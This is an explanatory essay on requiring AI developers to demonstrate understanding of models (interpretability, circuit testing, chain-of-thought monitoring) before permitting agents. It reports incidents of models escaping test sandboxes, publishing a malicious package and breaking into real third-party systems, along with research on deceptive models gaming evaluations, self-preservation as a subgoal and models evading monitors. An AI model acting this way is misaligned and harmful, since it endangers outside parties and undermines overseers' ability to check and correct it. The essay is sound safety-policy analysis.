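# How Well an AI Model Should Be Understood Before AI Agents Are Permitted

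## Background: withholding agents until models are understood

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Some researchers want developers to withhold agents, or at least the most autonomous ones, partly because nobody can yet reliably tell what goals the underlying models have learned. Under an understanding requirement, developers would withhold a specified kind of agent until researchers had passed a specified test of how well they understand the model. As of December 2026, no general delay on agents is in force. The current proposals, including those of Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, concern the further scaling and release of models.

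### Why nobody can read a model's goals

Today's agents run on large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random when training begins. A program feeds the network a truncated text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After a vast number of repetitions, the predictions are good. Developers then train the model further on answers that human raters like and on scored tasks, where the program reinforces whatever led to a high score.

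Engineers never write down how the model should summarise a document or what it should aim at. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the work to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the soil and the trellis but cannot foresee the exact shape.

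A developer can print out every weight in a finished model and every activation, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals. But nobody has a way to look up what all these numbers mean. No known block of weights holds the model's goal, and a model may not have a clearly defined goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that inferring a model's goal from its training can fail. In goal misspecification, the objective the developers wrote only loosely captures what they wanted, and the model satisfies it literally, much as people find loopholes in a statute. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective may be sound, but the model acquires a different goal that produces the same behaviour throughout training and testing. For example, if developers reward a model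 whenever its code passes a set of checks, it might come to aim at writing correct code, or at passing the checks by any means. Both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as honest work is the easiest way to pass, and the behaviour differs only once cheating becomes easier.

A behavioural test measures only what a model does, so it can distinguish such aims only in situations the tester thought to set up. It works even less well against deception. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable.

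### What turns a model into an agent

A model on its own produces text and stops. Ordinary software turns it into an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The software also saves notes and files and feeds them back in later, which serves as the agent's memory.

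OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, have all of these parts. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes agents that have their own cloud computer and browser, keep working after the first instruction, take on recurring jobs and delegate some work to sub-agents. Users can require a dot to ask before it takes certain actions.

Agency comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues tie it to how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and its affordances, their term for the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant and still have no affordances. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, sets out a more practical scale of five levels based on who controls the program.

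| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The whole course of the program |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, with what inputs | What the program's functions are |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
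| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing further |

Only the last two levels involve pursuing a goal over many steps, and the border between them is less clear than it looks in the table. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so their level depends on the constraints each one runs under, and two companies could deploy the same model at different levels.

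Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal and telling it what happened. A rule about agents therefore has to cover the surrounding software and permissions as well as the model's weights.

### Ways of looking inside

Interpretability is the study of a model's internals to find out how and why it behaves as it does. Early researchers hoped that each neuron, the network's smallest computing unit, would represent one thing, and in image models some did. One neuron, for example, detected cars by responding to wheel-detecting neurons beneath it. In language models, Amodei recounts, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition.

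A feature is a pattern of activation, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for a recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

where the *d*'s are a large fixed stock of patterns and almost all of the *a*'s are zero for any given text. Because only a few patterns may be active at once, each tends to settle on something a person can name. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in this way in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is decent evidence that the pattern plays a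 part in producing the behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

A circuit is a connected set of features or components that carries out one part of a model's computation. In Amodei's example, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". As of April 2025, Anthropic had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

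Probes require far fewer resources. A researcher collects activations from, for example, honest and dishonest answers, and fits a simple classifier to separate the two groups, often a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. The probe can then run alongside the model and raise an alarm. However, it detects only the property that the examples were labelled for, and it may instead separate the groups by an accidental difference, such as the length or tone of the answers.

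Another approach is to train a language model to take another model's activations as input and describe in words what they contain. This is attractive because anyone can read the descriptions. However, a description can read fluently and still be wrong, so it needs some independent check.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is easy to confuse with translation because both end with somebody reading text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads that reasoning and flags signs of bad intent. The monitor does not examine the model's internals.

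*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for taking a model's written reasoning seriously. Its large group of authors comes from the main AI companies and several research institutes. The argument starts from the standard model architecture, in which information within a single step flows only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to an early layer only through the words the model has already written. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which works as scratch memory and which people can understand by default. Models caught cheating have written things like "Let's hack".

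Korbak and colleagues recommend chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of safety among several, because it has limits. On tasks easy enough to do without writing, a model may reason in its activations and produce innocent-looking text. Heavier reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable English, and training a model to make its reasoning look good could make that reasoning less faithful. New designs that reason in numbers instead of words would remove the text altogether. The difference between monitoring a model and understanding it matters for an understanding requirement, because a developer could have an excellent chain-of-thought monitor and know next to nothing about the model's internals.

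### The case for withholding agents

A group led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Mila institute in Montreal, makes the more sweeping argument. An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it continues to exist and gains control over its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect self-preservation to emerge as a subgoal even when nobody intended it. An agent with this subgoal would do best to hide it while it is weaker than its overseers, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Because the worst outcome is human extinction and its likelihood is unknown, they hold that the precautionary principle applies, and that people should either not build superhuman agents or first find a way to make them safe by design.

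They would instead build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part generates theories about the world from data, and another answers questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it for science, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

Much of this argument depends on what a goal-seeking system would rationally do. Whether trained models seek goals in the required way is an empirical question, which a better view of their internals might help settle. The Scientist AI was a research plan when it was proposed.

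Mitchell and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion. They see no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They reviewed agent products and the research literature to assess how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. For several values, they find both benefits and risks, but for safety, security and privacy they find that more autonomy only increases risk. An early error can cascade through later steps, and a malicious third party can hijack an agent that has access to private data. At the lower four of their five levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders, but they lose that protection at the top level. Mitchell and colleagues cite the false alarm of 1980, when computers reported more than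 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking exposed the mistake. Their analysis is qualitative and gives no rates of harm at each level.

Bengio and colleagues want a different kind of system, and Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control permanently, however capable AI becomes. Neither proposal is strictly a requirement that models be understood before agents are permitted. Understanding a model could relieve Bengio's worry about unknown goals. It would do less to relieve Mitchell's worry, because a criminal could still hijack an agent that researchers understood thoroughly.

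### The case for making agents safe through use

Opponents of withholding agents point out that agents are already useful. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about a fifth of users of its coding agent Codex were knowledge workers, who used it to produce reports, spreadsheets and contracts. A delay, they argue, would take that away for a benefit that is hard to measure.

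They can add that people learn to supervise agents by working with them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. The summary *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that experienced users grant the agent more autonomy and also monitor it actively, that the agent often stops to ask for clarification, and that most actions carry little risk. According to the summary, Anthropic wants policymakers to ensure that people can intervene and to avoid rigid controls.

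Amodei has a separate objection that bears directly on any test. In April 2025 he thought it was too early for the law to require inspections of a model's internals, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, so he supported the aim of understanding them but opposed a mandate at that stage.

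Learning through use works well for faults that people can see and undo, but badly for a goal that stays hidden until the stakes are high, which is the case that worries Bengio. Both sides can cite events from 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face and had got past the restrictions of their test environments in several other incidents. The company also reportedly cancelled the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour. People found these faults by running the systems, but they found some of them only after outsiders had been hacked.

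### Agents are already in wide use

Agents are already in wide use in late 2026. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June. In July, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) put the combined weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, at 10 million. By the end of September the figure was over 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). In December OpenAI extended its dots agents, which act without prompting, to its $20-a-month plan. Dots can sign in to websites and make purchases. The user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

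Programmers have gone furthest in using AI agents. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Claude Code typically works unsupervised for about 45 seconds at a time. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

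Most large companies use AI agents but limit what they can do on their own. In a November 2026 study by PYMNTS, 89% of large US firms used agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 15% of the 501 US business leaders Deloitte surveyed had coordinated groups of agents working at scale, but 61% expected agents to run most of their processes by 2030 with little or no human involvement.

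An understanding requirement adopted now could impose a new delay on agents and withdraw products that tens of millions of people use every week. Or it could leave those products alone and govern only the next step in autonomy, such as agents that spend money without confirmation or run a business process without human approval. Either way, someone has to specify the test of understanding, and there are three main candidates. In a circuit test, researchers pass if they can explain the computations that produce the model's behaviour. In an auditing test, one team plants a hidden objective in a model, and other teams pass if they find it without being told what it is. In a prediction test, researchers pass if they can use the model's internals to forecast its behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

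## What the requirement must state

A drafter has to decide what a pass should prove before choosing between a circuit test, an auditing test and a prediction test. Two proposals help with that decision. In 2023 Hubinger asked how a developer could demonstrate that it understands a model. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers stop at a shared limit on model training until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring. Both proposals are about models in general, so a rule for agents has to adapt them.

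### The claim

An agent might be safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried, or because it would not try. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it would actually try to do.

Hubinger sorts evaluations by the assumption each one needs. Behavioural tests work reasonably well for capability because testers can train the model on the task they want to measure, and if the model is failing on purpose, the training pushes it towards succeeding. This doesn't work on a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Such a model already gives the answers that training rewards, so training leaves it unchanged, and nobody has a record of its real aims to check those answers against.

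| Kind of evaluation | What it can measure | What must be true for the result to count |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the model as it is | Capability or alignment | The model is not gaming the test |
| Train it on the task by trial and reward, then observe | Mainly capability | The model does not hold back the behaviour that would earn the reward |
| Train it on worked examples of the task, then observe | Capability | The model cannot steer its own training |
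| Examine how well the developer understands it | Potentially alignment | Unknown |

Hubinger wrote only question marks in the last cell of the table. He thinks the table also shows why behavioural tests cannot certify alignment, since the only one that measures it depends on the model not gaming the test, which is roughly what is in doubt.

Disguising the test better does not fully solve this. Hubinger borrows an example from the researcher Paul Christiano involving RSA-2048, a very large published number that nobody knows how to factor. A model could behave well until somebody shows it the factors. It can check them with one multiplication, but the testers cannot produce them, so they can never stage the situation in which it would misbehave. A real model would presumably look for a more ordinary signal, but recognising a fake is still often easier than making a convincing one. A cautious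 model can assume that it is in a test until it sees strong evidence that it is not. OpenAI conceded part of this point in a September 2026 update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) proposes evaluating the developer's understanding of its model rather than the model itself. The developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model it got and why. Hubinger also worried that if regulators settle early on outside auditors who test only behaviour, passing their tests could become synonymous with safety, and companies would have little reason to work on the problem of deceptive models.

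A developer's understanding of its agent does not show that the agent is safe, because the developer might understand that it is dangerous. The rule must therefore require both that the developer can explain why the agent behaves as it does and that this explanation gives good grounds to expect that the agent will not cause the harms on a stated list.

### The failures to rule out

Hubinger set two conditions for any such standard. It must not prescribe a method, and it must require enough understanding of a model to catch dangerous failures, with more understanding required as the model's capability rises, as measured by ordinary behavioural tests. He added that nobody could point to a model that researchers already understood that well. He mostly had in mind deception by a model that hides its aims, but the break-ins of 2026 suggest that this focus is too narrow for agents.

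In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems. All four happened in hacking exercises that one outside partner had built, where the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The testers told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

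Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. To reach its target, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, decided it was a complete replica, and broke into a stranger's system. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and downloaded and altered its user records anyway. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to stop did not work, and the model broke into a third party's machine instead.

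In the four cases, Anthropic diagnosed recklessness, which is a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents, or attempts to conceal evidence in any of the cases.

The experiments on Mythos 5 make the diagnosis fairly convincing. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said so at about 1% of its actions. The researchers then reran the moment when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding clues that the internet was real. With the clues, the model said its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted outside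 its sandbox in about 45% either way. It gave up the plan only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

An auditor who searched these models for a hidden objective might well have passed them, because they were pursuing the objective in the prompt. There are some hints of a different kind of concealment. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described their question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. A tool that translates activations into text also picked up a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated. But Anthropic treats this evidence as weak, since the tool can make things up, and an unspoken doubt about the facts is very different from a secret goal.

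Other incidents support this. Pachocki (2026) recounts in *An Alien Mind* that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly out of scope. This can happen even without a misconfigured test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

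The list of failures for an agent should therefore include exceeding the scope of a task, whatever the motive. A developer could be asked to explain when its agent will do this and why. Anthropic's experiments give an idea of what such an explanation could contain. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, but a banner forbidding access cut the rate at which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. Nobody knew these things before the break-ins. Anthropic's pre-release audits had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about realism and no solution within its scope, and any list of failures will have similar gaps.

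Hubinger intended his fallback for cases where drafters cannot foresee the failures. Developers would have to explain each failure after it happened, and he thought a record of explaining all of them exactly would be "a pretty high bar". He offered this only if AI advances slowly enough, and he recognised that nobody may be able to recover from some eventual failure.

Even the fallback would have been hard to meet in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause, so on a strict reading it would not have passed. It could still reduce the behaviour. Researchers trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same midpoint in training as the released model, with more tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning,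 where lower is better, that version had a median score of 2, against 4 for the released model. The drafter has to decide whether a repair like this counts as an explanation. It probably shouldn't, because suppressing one failure without knowing its cause teaches a developer little about the next one.

### Average case or worst case

Suppose *f*(*x*) is the probability that an agent does something on the forbidden list in situation *x*. Under an average-case assurance, the mean of *f* over a specified range of situations is below a limit. Under a worst-case guarantee, *f*(*x*) is below the limit for every situation *x* the agent could meet.

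Hubinger wants worst-case assurance that does not depend on any narrow range of situations. He argues that if a developer only has to show that its understanding holds up on average over a familiar sample, the rule has the same weakness as a behavioural test, because the failures that matter are rare and lie outside the sample.

If an agent fails in one situation in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests will miss the failure 99% of the time. It would take about 3 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, assuming the tests resemble real use and the model cannot distinguish them from it.

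The measured rate of harmful behavior depends heavily on which situations are counted. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found only the four incidents, which came from seven runs, or about one run in 70 million. But when Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The comparison is loose, since the transcripts came from many models and most offered no chance of a break-in. Still, a company could truthfully quote either number if the rule did not specify the situations.

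Nobody knows how to give a worst-case guarantee. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies model internals, points out that researchers can find evidence of a deceptive circuit but can hardly show that there isn't one. He asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. One commenter replied that if researchers understood 99.9%, they could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. Nanda also doubted that understanding each piece would be enough, because many pieces that each make sense can still combine into something nobody expected.

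A workable requirement falls between an average and a guarantee over every situation. The drafter can specify the agent's tools, its permissions, and the systems it can reach, then let an adversary choose the situation within those limits. The assurance must hold for whatever the adversary finds. This falls short of proof, since the adversary may miss something, but it would prevent a company from passing by testing only on easy cases.

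### Whether to name a method

Hubinger's other condition is that the standard should not prescribe how the developer comes to understand its model. Techniques change quickly, and developers will more readily accept a standard that leaves the choice to them. He said interpretability should be one way to meet the standard, but stressed that he was not asking for a standard based on it.

Someone still has to specify what would demonstrate understanding, and Hubinger could not. He considered auditing games, prediction tests and techniques for testing explanations of circuits, and found each insufficient as it stood. He also suggested a new test, in which testers find some behaviour in a model and the developer must remove it solely by taking out training data. Developers can train a fault away by adding examples of the right behaviour without knowing what caused it, but to choose which existing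 data to delete, they must know which data the behaviour came from. Applied literally, this test requires retraining the model each time, which nobody can afford for the largest models, and he had no cheaper approximation.

Chain-of-thought monitoring shows what can happen to a rule that names a method. In December 2025 it looked like a strong candidate for such a rule. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, and measures it with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training used to produce reasoning models, did not seem to erode this advantage at the scale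 then in use. In March 2026 OpenAI still judged that its models' ability to control their written reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring.

By September the assessment had changed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the technique was diminishing, and the reasons he gave are likely to apply to later models too.

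OpenAI had tried never to reward or punish a model's written reasoning, so that the model had no incentive to hide anything there. This is hard to keep up with agents, because their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, exchanges with other AI systems and tool use, many of which developers have to supervise. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, has made them much more capable without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

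The decline has limits. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thought evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore become better behaved and harder to check at the same time, and a rule that tracked only one of these changes would have missed the other.

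Even fully legible reasoning can mislead. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic deleted the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

It seems safer for the requirement to name the failures a developer must be able to detect and leave the choice of tool open. A rule written in December 2025 with the wording "the developer must operate an effective chain-of-thought monitor" would have relied on a method that weakened within nine months.

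### Pachocki's milestone

Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, and are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then they depend on checking models, and their main way of doing so is getting worse. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

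In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, he turned this into a proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross those limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, "such as the development of a successor to CoT monitors".

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

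*L* = −(1/*N*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ]

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's own internal code. The middle column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

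| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot predict |

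Small increases on this scale have accompanied large jumps in ability, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects that as models approach 0.68–0.70, current forms of alignment auditing will degrade further and models will become more aware that they are being tested. He thinks AI systems could produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that progress on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

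He lists several weaknesses of the measure himself. Companies use different data, which makes scores hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and a tiny improvement close to it may mean a big gain in intelligence. The measure also misses changes made after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. This is a serious flaw for a rule about agents, because much of what makes a model useful as an agent came in those years, from reasoning training and the software around the model, and a limit on log-perplexity would have captured little of it.

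Comparing companies looks easier. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, split into tokens the same way, and scored 0.819. For companies that split text differently, Microsoft suggested measuring per byte of text instead.

For the capability half of Hubinger's design, Pachocki offers a scale on which to set a first limit, though he does not commit to one. He leaves a larger gap in the understanding half because he does not say what a successor to chain-of-thought monitors would have to do. That half is about where it was in 2023. To make the milestone enforceable, somebody would have to specify which misbehaviour the new monitor must catch, how often it must catch it, how many false alarms are acceptable, and whether it must still work on a model that is trying to evade it. Even then, the rule would require developers to monitor agents rather than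 understand them. That may be acceptable, but the drafter should make the choice explicit.

### The case against any such requirement

Some researchers think nobody can meet an understanding requirement. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like weather or brains, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracking individual molecules. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and the model would not need to be so big if a paragraph could capture what they do. Any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

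Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite weak results from past interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. Explaining how one 70-billion-parameter model handled a single task took months, and the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to steer the model directly.

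This is a strong objection to a rule that demands a full account of a model's circuits. It is much weaker against a rule that prescribes no method, since the approach they favour also reads the model's internals and could count towards a pass. The comparison with weather even supports the case for prediction tests, because forecasters can prove their skill without tracking molecules. But the comparison fails in one respect, because a model, unlike the weather, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

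Nanda's objection is broader because it applies to every method. He once believed that studying a model's internals was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, reasoning that a deceptive model can fake its outputs more easily than its internals. He now considers this a double standard, because the tools for reading internals also make errors, and he does not think these are easier to fix than the flaws of behavioural tests. For systems far more intelligent than people, he expects neither approach to give high reliability, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If he is right, requiring that level of reliability would amount to banning such systems.

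He admits that he cannot foresee what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He also expects the systems that come before superintelligence to be much easier to evaluate, so his pessimism does not apply directly to the agents of 2026.

Nanda still wants people to study internals, because checks of internals may make different errors from other methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a check of the internals misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of dangerous models get past both. If the internals check misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the figure stays at 20%. A mediocre tool can therefore be very useful if it misses different models from the other tests. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI" would be incredibly helpful.

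The Mythos 5 incident is a small piece of evidence for this. The model's written reasoning misled the monitor, while the translated activations hinted that something was wrong. Anthropic's investigators still put the most trust in the written reasoning and the model's answers to questions, because they have the most experience interpreting those.

A regulator would face a more serious version of the same difficulty. One researcher who replied to Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without showing them bad behaviour. If that is right, a company could spend a long time disputing a failing result that was based only on the model's internals, and the rule would have to specify in advance whether such a result is enough to keep withholding an agent.

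## Testing whether the model's circuits are explained

A company and a regulator would have less to dispute about a finding about a model's internals if they agreed beforehand how to score it. Circuit researchers have proposed several scoring methods. In a test based on these methods, an assessor might first choose a behaviour, such as turning back when a website forbids access. The developer would then name the circuit it believes produces the behaviour and say what each part does. Finally, the assessor would run the model with everything outside that circuit removed or replaced, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

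*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding understandable algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details. The main difficulty is deciding when a simplification is still faithful.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write *B*(model) for how well the full model performs the behaviour, and *B*(circuit) for how well it performs when only the circuit works normally. The circuit is faithful if the two numbers are close. It is complete if it contains every part that the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. To check this, the assessor disables the same set of components *K* in both and compares

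*B*(circuit without *K*) with *B*(model without *K*)

for many choices of *K*. If the full model holds up better, it has a backup that the circuit omits. Finally, the circuit is minimal if it has no idle parts, so that removing any one of them makes the performance worse.

Completeness probably matters most for agents. A developer might switch off a circuit that makes an agent ignore access limits, then see the behavior return because a backup circuit took over.

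Even circuits that experts have published can fall short as explanations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six of them, checking whether each one preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is concentrated in it, and whether it is minimal. For two of the six, deleting a fifth of the connections made little difference.

The result also depends on how the assessor removes a component. Setting its activations to zero, or to their average, can give later layers a value they never normally receive, and the model may then fail because of the strange value rather than the missing information. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, instead substitutes the activation that the component produced on another input. That value is in the normal range but is unrelated to the current input.

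### Causal scrubbing step by step

Causal scrubbing applies such swaps to a whole explanation at once. Suppose a small network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines their answers, while component C and the third number play no part. A program tests this on an input such as (5, 6, 7), working backwards from the output:

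1. According to the explanation, D depends only on whether at least one of the first two numbers is above 3. Any input with the same answer should do just as well, so the program picks one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
2. For (8, 0, 4), A should signal yes and B should signal no. The program takes A's activation from a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B's from one whose second number is not, such as (7, 2, 2).
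3. Everything that the explanation calls irrelevant gets its value from a random input. This includes C, and also the third number wherever it feeds into A or B.
4. The program computes the output from this patchwork, repeats the exercise many times, and compares the average loss with that of the untouched model. (Loss is a measure of prediction error. For a language model it is usually the log-perplexity that Pachocki uses.)

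If the explanation is right, the swaps should do no harm.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that checks whether the brackets in a sequence balance. The researchers' explanation starts with three attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no bracket closes before one has opened. The researchers then added claims about where the heads get their information. The explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance when they added the claims about the first two heads, 84% when they added those about the third head instead, and only 72% when they added all of them.

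So the most detailed explanation got the lowest score. Each extra claim permits more swaps, which gives the test more chances to expose a mistake. A pass mark based on this score alone would reward developers for giving vague explanations.

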